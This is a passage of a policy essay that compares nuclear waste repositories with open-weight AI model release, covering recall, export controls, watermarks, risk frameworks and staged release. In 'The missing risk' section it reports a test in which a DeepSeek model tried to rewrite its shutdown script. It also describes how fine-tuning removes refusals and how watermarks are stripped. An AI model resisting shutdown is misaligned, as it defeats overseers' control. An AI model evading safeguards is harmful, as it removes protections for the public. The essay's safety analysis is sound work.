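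Retrieving only part of the waste would also help. In late 2025 BGE lowered a camera into a chamber that holds 1,293 drums of intermediate-level waste. These are about 1 percent of the drums in the mine but contained about 60 percent of the radioactivity that the original operator declared. Most were intact. The radiation at the top of the heap was 167 millisieverts an hour, enough to give a worker the usual annual limit of 20 millisieverts in about seven minutes. BGE intends to apply in 2027 to retrieve this chamber's waste first. Retrieving it would not cut the long-term dose by 60 percent, however, because BGE now calculates that almost all the storage areas contribute about equally to that dose.

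### A hundred years to change one's mind

A 2013 German law on choosing a repository site distinguishes retrievability, a planned technical means of removing containers, from recovery, an unplanned removal in an emergency (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2013). By those definitions, emptying Asse II would be a recovery. France is planning for retrievability at Cigéo, a proposed repository in clay about 500 metres underground in the east of the country. Cigéo would hold about 83,000 cubic metres of high-level and long-lived intermediate-level waste.

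French law requires disposal at Cigéo to remain reversible for at least 100 years. During that time, later generations must be able to take packages out, change the design or choose another way of managing the waste. The containers and tunnels therefore have to last that long, and the machines that put packages in must be able to pull them out. Reversing disposal becomes harder and more expensive as the operator seals the cells, then backfills the galleries and finally closes the site.

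The French government's cost estimate for Cigéo, which covers 151 years from design to closure, has risen from 25 billion to 33.3 billion euros, Modern Ghana reports. France does not plan to set aside money for retrieving the waste, so later generations will be able to reverse the decision but will have to pay for it themselves.

Reversibility also creates a safety risk. While the tunnels are open, safety depends partly on people looking after them, and a war or an economic collapse could leave the repository unsealed. An operator has to weigh that risk against the chance to correct a mistake.

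A model developer has no such period once people have downloaded the weights, so it has to create one before publication through staged release.

### Models that developers withdrew

On 15 April 2024 a Microsoft research team published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and took it down within about a day. The team said it had missed toxicity testing, a check for abusive or harmful output that Microsoft required before release. People who had already downloaded the weights soon posted copies on Hugging Face. Microsoft had released the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives everyone irrevocable permission to copy and change the material, so it had no obvious legal grounds to object.

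In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its official copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, from Hugging Face. The model had been public for almost two years, and other users uploaded identical copies within days. Runway gave no public reason for the removal. Eight months earlier, Stanford researchers had found images of child sexual abuse in a dataset that the model's developers had drawn on for training. The researchers had recommended that, wherever feasible, people stop distributing versions of the model that lacked safeguards. It is not known whether this prompted the removal.

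Runway's removal of the model mainly inconvenienced law-abiding users, because many programs downloaded it automatically from the official address and stopped working. The model's licence reserved a right to restrict misuse remotely and required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But the files contain no mechanism for restricting anyone, and a person making illegal images is unlikely to comply with a licence.

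Developers have also withdrawn hosted access to models. In November 2025 Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out models, after a US senator complained that it had invented a serious allegation about her. People could still download the weights. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two hosted models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, according to Lawfare. A similar order to Z.ai could have stopped further official downloads, but not the use of copies people already had.

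These cases are only moderately strong evidence. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because a check was missing, without having discovered any danger, and neither Microsoft nor Runway is known to have pursued the copies. A determined recall backed by governments might remove more of them. Obscure models that nobody copied may also disappear for good without anyone noticing, so the famous failures make the average upload seem more permanent than it is. But a model dangerous enough to recall would probably also be capable enough that many people would have saved it.

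Partial success is also worth less for a model than for waste. If BGE removes a fraction f of the radioactivity from Asse II, the amount left is

A × (1 − f)

where A is the starting amount. Removing 99 percent leaves 1 percent. If someone deletes 99 of the 100 copies of a model, the last copy still has all of the model's abilities, and its owner can make 99 more. Deleting copies does make the model harder to find, which Casper and colleagues accept as a real reduction in access.

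### What recall laws and export controls can reach

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as keeping a system from reaching the market, and recall as getting it back from those who deploy it or putting it out of service.

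A provider can comply by switching off a hosted model. With published weights, it can delete its own copy, ask hosting sites to delete theirs and tell known business users to stop. A bank or hospital would probably obey. But the provider cannot identify everyone who downloaded the model or disable copies on other people's computers. A car maker also has trouble reaching every owner in a recall, but it can start from registration records, and most owners want the fault repaired, whereas someone who downloaded a model to misuse it wants to keep the faulty version.

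According to *Beyond the Binary*, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models recognises that misuse is hard to monitor after an open release, so it encourages developers to put safeguards in place beforehand, document the model clearly and warn those who build on it. *Beyond the Binary* also illustrates how little licence terms can do with the case of Chinese researchers who allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

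A recall would have more effect on a very large model than on a small one. Running a very large model takes several expensive chips, so most people use it through a hosting company, which a regulator can order to stop. A small model can run on a user's own laptop, with no hosting company for the regulator to order. Even a large model remains available to anyone who can rent suitable machines in a country that does not enforce the order.

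Export controls have similar limits. A US rule of January 2025 covered the weights of some advanced closed models but excluded published ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out. The next administration dropped the rule in May 2025. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate because a government can stop a shipment of processors much more easily than it can stop a file.

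Lawfare reports that the Trump administration has considered restricting trade with Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, and making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. More than 230 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against broad restrictions. Hosting liability would make the models less convenient for ordinary American businesses, but criminals could still download them from abroad.

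If a government applied export controls to the weights themselves, developers would have to check who was downloading them. Just Security objects that this would destroy the open access that makes such models useful and would do little about domestic misuse. The objection is persuasive for models that pose little danger, but losing open access might be acceptable for a very dangerous model, though only if the checks were in place before the first download.

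### Watching a site and remembering it

BGE can monitor Asse II because the waste is in one place. It surveys the ground surface every year, measures how the pillars deform, detects cracking with sensors in boreholes, and tests groundwater and brine. If any of these measurements changes, staff can use it to decide where to look next. After closure, a government could keep testing wells and watching for new drilling for as long as it chose.

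A repository also has a location that people can record and mark. The DOE plans to surround WIPP with an earth bank and granite monuments carrying warnings in seven languages, and to send records to archives in many places.

Records deteriorate sooner than the waste does. BGE has had to check and correct its database of Asse II's radioactive contents several times. The 2025 laser scan of the intermediate-level chamber gave a volume of about 9,150 cubic metres, but planners had assumed 7,000. The waste had been there for about 50 years, in a country with stable archives and with an operator on site throughout.

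Copies of a published model are not kept in one place where anyone could put a sensor or a warning. A developer can count downloads from its official page, but that count leaves out copies that people pass on. Hugging Face alone hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to *Beyond the Binary*, and nobody could inspect them all by hand.

A public register of withdrawn models could still be useful. It could list each model's checksum, the reason for withdrawal and any known modified versions. Hosting sites could then block exact copies automatically, and a hospital could find out that the model it was using had a serious flaw. But changing a single number in the weights changes the checksum, and so does compressing the model to run on a smaller machine, so altered copies could get past the block. The register would also help people find dangerous models, so it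 might have to leave out some details.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

One common way to fingerprint a model is to train it to give unusual answers to a set of secret questions. If a suspicious service gives the same answers, it is probably running that model or a modified version.

The method can work even if fine-tuning erases most of the fingerprint. Suppose that a developer plants 20 secret questions, and an unrelated model has a one in a thousand chance of giving the planted answer to each. The chance of three or more matches by accident is about

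(20 × 19 × 18) / (3 × 2 × 1) × 0.001³ = 0.0000011

or roughly one in a million. The developer could therefore lose 17 of the 20 answers and still identify the model with confidence, provided that the matches are independent.

A watermark marks what a model produces. In a typical text watermark, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one half. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count how many words come from the favoured halves. If g of T words do, the detector calculates

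z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

which measures how far the count is from the expected half. In an ordinary text of 200 words, about 100 would come from the favoured halves. If 140 do, z is 5.7, and the chance of getting that many by accident is less than one in ten million.

This works well for a hosted model, because the company runs the software that adds the watermark, but someone with the weights can run the model without that software. Developers can train the weights themselves to produce a watermark, but anyone with a copy can weaken it with further fine-tuning or have another model reword the text. The original release of Stable Diffusion added an invisible watermark to its images, and users could switch it off by deleting a line of code.

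Checking for a fingerprint also requires the developer to query the suspicious model, and checking for a watermark requires someone to obtain the model's output. A person who runs a model privately to plan an attack may expose neither the model nor its output. At Asse II, by contrast, BGE knows where the brine enters and can sample it at any time.

Fingerprints are still worth embedding, even though they don't give the developer control over copies of a withdrawn model. They could help a hosting site find disguised copies, a company prove that a competitor had broken its licence, and investigators work out which model an attacker used. The developer could use the investigators' finding to correct its next safety case, much as engineers can use a recognisable mix of isotopes in a leak to identify which barrier failed.

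### Whether retrievability carries over

A repository operator may not rely on being able to retrieve the waste. The same rule should apply to published weights, so their safety case should give no credit for the possibility of recall. Asse II is a good argument for the rule. Germany's parliament required retrieval in 2013, and the hoist will not be ready until 2039 at the earliest, although the operator has legal authority, public money and a map of the chambers. Retrievability itself does not carry over to published weights, because a model developer has no record of where the copies are. Copies of WizardLM-2 had spread before its developer finished a test.

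A developer should still prepare to withdraw a model, since removing it quickly reduces casual use and warns people who rely on it. The plan could name who makes the decision, which hosting sites and large business users to contact, and what to tell the public. The developer could agree in advance with the main hosting sites that they will also remove modified versions, which would otherwise stay available there. It should also check that its licence does not grant irrevocable permission to use anything it may later want to withdraw. A revocable licence would give the developer a legal claim against companies that kept using the model, but it would also make honest businesses reluctant to build on a model they might lose.

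## The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework: managing risk without the developer's control

A developer that cannot recall a model has to manage its risks mainly before release. In November 2026 Concordia AI, the safety organisation behind DeepSeek's red lines, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which describes how to do this. They started from general protocols for frontier models that Concordia AI had written with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They checked whether each protocol assumes that the developer controls access to the model, and proposed a substitute for each one that does.

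Risk management for published weights can't rely on protocols such as customer checks and filters. A repository operator similarly leaves guards and fences out of its safety case. The substitutes for these protocols are measures taken before release, chiefly in choosing the training data, or measures taken by others, such as hosting sites and companies that adapt the model.

### Why the threshold is lower for published weights

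Concordia AI and Z.ai judge a release on four dimensions. The deployment environment is where people run the model and under what rules. The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm, including careless users and faults in the model itself. Enabling capability means the abilities that make the harm possible, and societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb. Concordia AI and Z.ai give no formula for this and expect developers to weigh the four together.

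Publishing the weights makes the first three worse. People can run the model in places with no rules or oversight, and every kind of adversary gets it at once. The developer also has to count both the abilities the model has at release and those a well-funded team could add by fine-tuning. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore sets a lower capability threshold for published models than for hosted ones.

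An invented example shows how far apart the two thresholds could be. Let L be the highest acceptable score on a hacking test for what users can actually do. A hosted model's safeguards hold back s points of its ability, while fine-tuning adds g points to a published one. Tested without safeguards before release, the models may score at most

hosted: L + s

published: L − g

If L is 70, s is 15 and g is 10, a company could host a model that scores 85 but could publish only one that scores 60 or less. The difference is s + g, and nobody yet knows how to estimate g well.

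Published weights can also make a society more resilient, because defenders can run and adapt them too. Concordia AI and Z.ai accept that a model that is safe enough for a resilient society may be too dangerous for a fragile one. But weights published in one country are available in every country. The framework does not settle whether a developer should judge a release by the resilience of the most exposed country, which could rule out most capable models, or accept that some countries will face more risk than they can absorb.

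### Three zones

The assessment puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is acceptable even for versions that someone has modified to do harm, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra measures, so the developer restricts access or widens it in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

Yellow models are the difficult case because a company can host them behind filters, but cannot rely on those filters, or on the models' refusals, once the weights are out. A yellow model should therefore stay on the developer's servers, or go only to approved users, until there is evidence that it belongs in green. The three zones thus give roughly two answers about whether to publish, "yes" and "not yet". If a published model later turns out to be red, only hosting sites, defenders and other outsiders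 can respond.

The framework also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with closed models, much as DeepSeek's tiers do. It calls for developers to check whether the combined risk from successive releases is becoming too high.

### The missing risk

Concordia AI and Z.ai leave loss of control out of their list of risks that openness makes worse because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk compared with hosting the model. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. The red lines they borrow from the general protocols still include one for loss of control, but they give developers no advice on whether that line should be stricter for published weights, as it is for misuse.

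There is a case for leaving it out, because a model that resists its operators is dangerous whoever hosts it, and independent researchers can study the problem more easily in open models. However, Concordia AI's test of a DeepSeek model, published the same month, supports including it. The model tried to rewrite its shutdown script far more often without DeepSeek's hosted filters, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The evidence is directly relevant but weak, since it comes from one model in an artificial test. A developer can also stop running a hosted model if it notices such behaviour.

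In a repository safety case, a lack of evidence would not normally be enough to rule out a possible cause of failure. NEA (2015), a report on a workshop about repository scenarios, describes how Canada's waste agency handled meteorites. The agency listed them as a possible cause, then ruled them out because a damaging hit was too unlikely on a site of about 6 square kilometres with the waste 500 metres down. It put this reason in writing, so reviewers can challenge it.

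### How engineers list what could go wrong

Waste agencies keep many lists of features, events and processes (FEPs), including the Canadian one. A feature is a physical part of the system, such as the backfill. An event, such as an explosion, is brief compared with the period under assessment, while a process, such as corrosion, continues for much of it. NEA's *International Features, Events and Processes (IFEP) List for the Deep Geological Disposal* (2019) contains 268 entries, counting group headings, sorted by whether they concern the waste package, the repository, the rock, the surface environment or something outside the system. Each entry includes an explanation of how the item could affect safety. The entry on surface activities includes the example of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in India in 1967 that a dam is thought to have triggered.

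Agencies build scenarios by asking which FEPs could stop a barrier from working. SKB's canisters, for example, must withstand a pressure of 45 megapascals. Every kilometre of ice overhead adds about 9 megapascals, so an unexpectedly thick ice sheet could push the pressure above that limit and needs a separate scenario. According to NEA (2020), the Swiss have instead started with detailed descriptions of how the repository might evolve, then used the FEP list to check that nothing was missing.

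An agency checks its list by holding internal workshops, bringing in outside reviewers and comparing its entries with those of other countries. Some agencies also draw up a grid showing how each FEP affects the others, which can expose a missing interaction. NEA accepts that it is impossible to prove a list complete, so many agencies add "what-if" scenarios, in which they assume that a barrier has failed without needing to know why.

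A method that ecologists use to count fish gives a rough idea of how much a list is missing. They catch and mark some fish, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If two teams independently list n1 and n2 hazards, and m hazards are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n1 × n2 / m

If two teams list 200 and 180 hazards, with 150 in common, the capture-recapture estimate of the total is 240. The combined list has 230, so about ten are missing. Repository teams often start from the same NEA list, which inflates the overlap and would make their lists look more complete than they are. The method also assumes that no new hazards appear.

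For a repository, that last assumption is nearly true. The NEA published its first list in 2000 and calls the latest version, *International Features, Events and Processes (IFEP) List for the Deep Geological Disposal* (2024), a minor update, which followed a review of one Swedish catalogue and newer references. People are the main source of new hazards, but only twelve entries cover future human actions, and just one of these covers all technological development.

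### Listing adversaries instead of attacks

New hazards for published weights come mainly from people. If the 240 hazards were ways of attacking or improving a model, and people invented five more each month, there would be 300 after a year. The list of 230 would then cover 77 percent of them instead of 96. In early 2025, researchers published a trick for making a model keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait". A list from 2024 would probably have left it out.

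One response is to classify the people who might misuse a model, since their skills and budgets vary less than their methods. Concordia AI and Z.ai use four types: ordinary users, who rely on published tricks; skilled developers, who fine-tune on a single machine; professional teams, who can retrain a whole model; and well-resourced actors, who have money, data and computing comparable to a developer's. The types are linked, because an ordinary user can download what a professional team has made.

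Zhang's finer classification uses six attributes, each with five levels except infrastructure, which has four, so there are 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 possible profiles. One of his examples is a radicalised graduate student in microbiology with access to a university laboratory, less than 1,000 dollars and several months. Another is a group of five criminals with rented equipment, up to a million dollars and less than a week. The two need different tests, though both might be described as "moderately capable". The student already knows the science, so the test should measure how much the model helps with planning. The criminals know little about their target, so their test should measure how quickly the model can provide the knowledge they lack.

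Zhang checked his classification against a published method for building taxonomies, whose criteria include a plausible example for every level and no changes in the last round of revision. His classification passed, but he did the checking himself, and one round without changes is weak evidence that the classification will stay stable over the next five years. He left the top and bottom levels open-ended and allowed for new rows.

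The evidence behind the levels is also historical. A study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 found that nearly all cost less than 50,000 dollars. This figure helps set an adversary's budget, but the same budget will pay for more fine-tuning as computing gets cheaper. A list of adversaries therefore goes out of date more slowly than a list of attacks, but a developer still has to keep updating what each adversary can do.

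Zhang surveyed twelve companies' safety policies in April 2026 and noted that major open-weight developers, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had largely not described their adversaries in public. The most specific description came from the American company Magic, which described an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and a million dollars of computing.

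A near-complete catalogue that needs only a minor update every few years depends on slow change, so it will not work for published weights. Writing down the reasons for leaving things out, comparing the list with other people's and using what-if scenarios do not depend on slow change. In its what-if scenarios, a developer could assume in turn that the refusals are gone, that someone has restored the knowledge that was filtered out, that the model has the best available tools and that defenders have not patched their systems. The developer would not need to know how any of these came about, but would still have to estimate how capable the model would then be.

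### Deciding in steps

Posiva asked the Finnish government for a decision in principle on the repository in May 1999, according to an appraisal by STUK. It later needed separate licences to build and to operate. It applied for the operating licence on 30 December 2021, and STUK began its review in May 2022, once it had enough material. The government wanted STUK's opinion by the end of 2023. STUK reported deficiencies in Posiva's submission, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator on track for repository decision by year-end*, and the government extended the deadline three times. STUK gave a favourable opinion in August 2026, more than two and a half years late.

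The delay was inconvenient, but the fuel stayed in storage and the rock did not change, so measurements from 2021 were still valid in 2026.

The steps continue after the licence. STUK proposed that Posiva complete its first periodic safety assessment within ten years and update the long-term safety case once the system is running, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). Posiva will bury no more than 60 canisters a year, so by then it will have buried at most 600 of about 3,300, or 18 percent. If the assessment reveals a fault, Posiva can change the design for the remaining canisters and, at some cost, dig up those already buried.

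Staged release is the nearest equivalent for a model. Z.ai used it for GLM-5.3, and Thinking Machines has proposed a longer version.

| | Onkalo | GLM-5.3 | Thinking Machines' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Decision in principle, construction, operation, closure | Vetted security partners, wider access through an API, published weights | Access for defenders and vetted researchers, monitored public access, possibly published weights |
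| Time | More than a century | Z.ai delayed the weights by two weeks | Not fixed, but fast |
| Who decides | The government, which needs STUK's approval for the operating licence | Z.ai | The developer |
| Test for the next step | Law and regulations | Completed safety evaluations | Still to be worked out |

Z.ai co-wrote the framework, which presents the company's own release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. The description of the release omits how many partners tested the model and what result would have stopped the release. Without these details, it is hard to tell whether each stage of the release depended on test results or followed a fixed schedule.

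Thinking Machines is more open about the gaps in its plan. It says it hasn't yet settled what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage, or what evidence should halt it. Its most useful suggestion is a stage of hosted fine-tuning, in which people can retrain a model that stays on the company's servers. The company can watch what they do and cut them off, so it learns how people modify the model while it can still decide not to release the weights. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial reason to recommend one, but the argument is sound.

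### Whether staging only delays release

Critics can object that staging only delays the harm if the weights are eventually released. Attackers get the same file a few weeks later, while researchers and small companies lose weeks of access. A competitor may also publish a similar model in the meantime.

One reply is that stages produce evidence, and that the weights need not come out in the end. Thinking Machines does not treat publication as automatic. How much evidence a stage can produce depends on how many people take part. If n people use a model and none of them misuses it seriously, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as about

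3 / n

at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After a trial with 10,000 users and no incidents, the rate could still be 0.03 percent, which would mean 300 serious cases among a million later users. Even that is optimistic, because people planning an attack will avoid a service that is watching them. Stages are therefore good at revealing common accidents and weak at revealing what determined adversaries will do. Vetted testers who attack the model on purpose can partly make up for this.

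The other reply is that releasing a model in stages gives defenders time. In the earlier example of a software flaw, a two-week head start would cut users' exposure only from 12 weeks to 10. Z.ai's two-week delay therefore helped only a little, unless the partners had started well before it. The head start is also wasted if the people with early access are not the ones who must make the repairs.

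The objection applies to any staged release in which no result could stop publication and defenders don't use the extra time, but not to one where the developer has written down in advance what would make it stop publication.

Finland's long reviews and ten-year reassessments depend on slow change. A model that spent four and a half years under review would be obsolete, and so would many of the tests it had passed. Thinking Machines accepts that its stages must be quick, or what defenders learn from them will be out of date. But the rule that someone with the power to refuse must make a fresh decision at each step, against criteria set beforehand, works at any speed. Reassessment has to happen before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends new tests whenever the developer makes an important change, such as to the training data or the tools a model can use,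 which suits software better than a fixed schedule.

### Outside review

STUK and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on Posiva's project since 2000, Xinhua reports. That is about ten people working full-time throughout. They also ran their own dose calculations instead of relying on Posiva's.

Nobody has published a comparable figure for an open model. Four organisations tested Inkling before its release and, according to Thinking Machines, found no abilities that would meaningfully raise the risk above that of existing open models. Thinking Machines does not report how long they had or how many people took part. Ten people working for a month would total less than one person-year. For gpt-oss, OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days.

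The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. STUK's total includes supervising construction of the first facility of its kind. Posiva will also use the design for a century, whereas a model may have a successor within months. Even so, a reviewer with a few weeks can check only some of the developer's tests and will rarely have time to devise new ones.

Auditors need access as much as they need time. The framework recommends giving them full access to the weights and the model's internal workings before release, because hostile users can change the weights. Thinking Machines describes the fine-tuning that removed Inkling's refusals as its own work, not that of its outside testers. If outside testers can only send a model questions, the public will be able to examine it more thoroughly on release day than the testers could before.

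Outside reviewers of models also lack STUK's authority. According to World Nuclear News, the Finnish government could not grant the operating licence without a favourable opinion from STUK. STUK must also confirm that the facility is ready before Posiva can start. METR could only make recommendations about gpt-oss.

Once released, open models get far more outside review than a repository does. Thousands of researchers can look for flaws, and Concordia AI and Z.ai reasonably count this among the main benefits of openness. But this review happens after the release, which can't be undone, so what the reviewers find can help only defenders and the developer's next model.

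STUK could build up 250 person-years of knowledge because the site and the basic design stayed the same. Reviewers cannot do that with any single AI model, but they could build up knowledge of test methods, common mistakes and how earlier models improved after release. A permanent team would carry that knowledge from one model to the next. Full access, independent calculations and the power to withhold approval do not depend on slow change.

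Zhang proposes an audit designed for fast releases. An independent body would first check that a developer's safety policy describes its adversaries on all six attributes. For every new model, however soon it followed the last, the body would then check that the tests matched those descriptions and file the results in a public register, leaving out dangerous details. Developers would register the descriptions before anyone knew the results, as medical researchers register their trial plans, so a company could not quietly substitute a weaker adversary after a bad score. The auditors would not decide whether a model was safe to publish, so someone else would still need the power to block its release.
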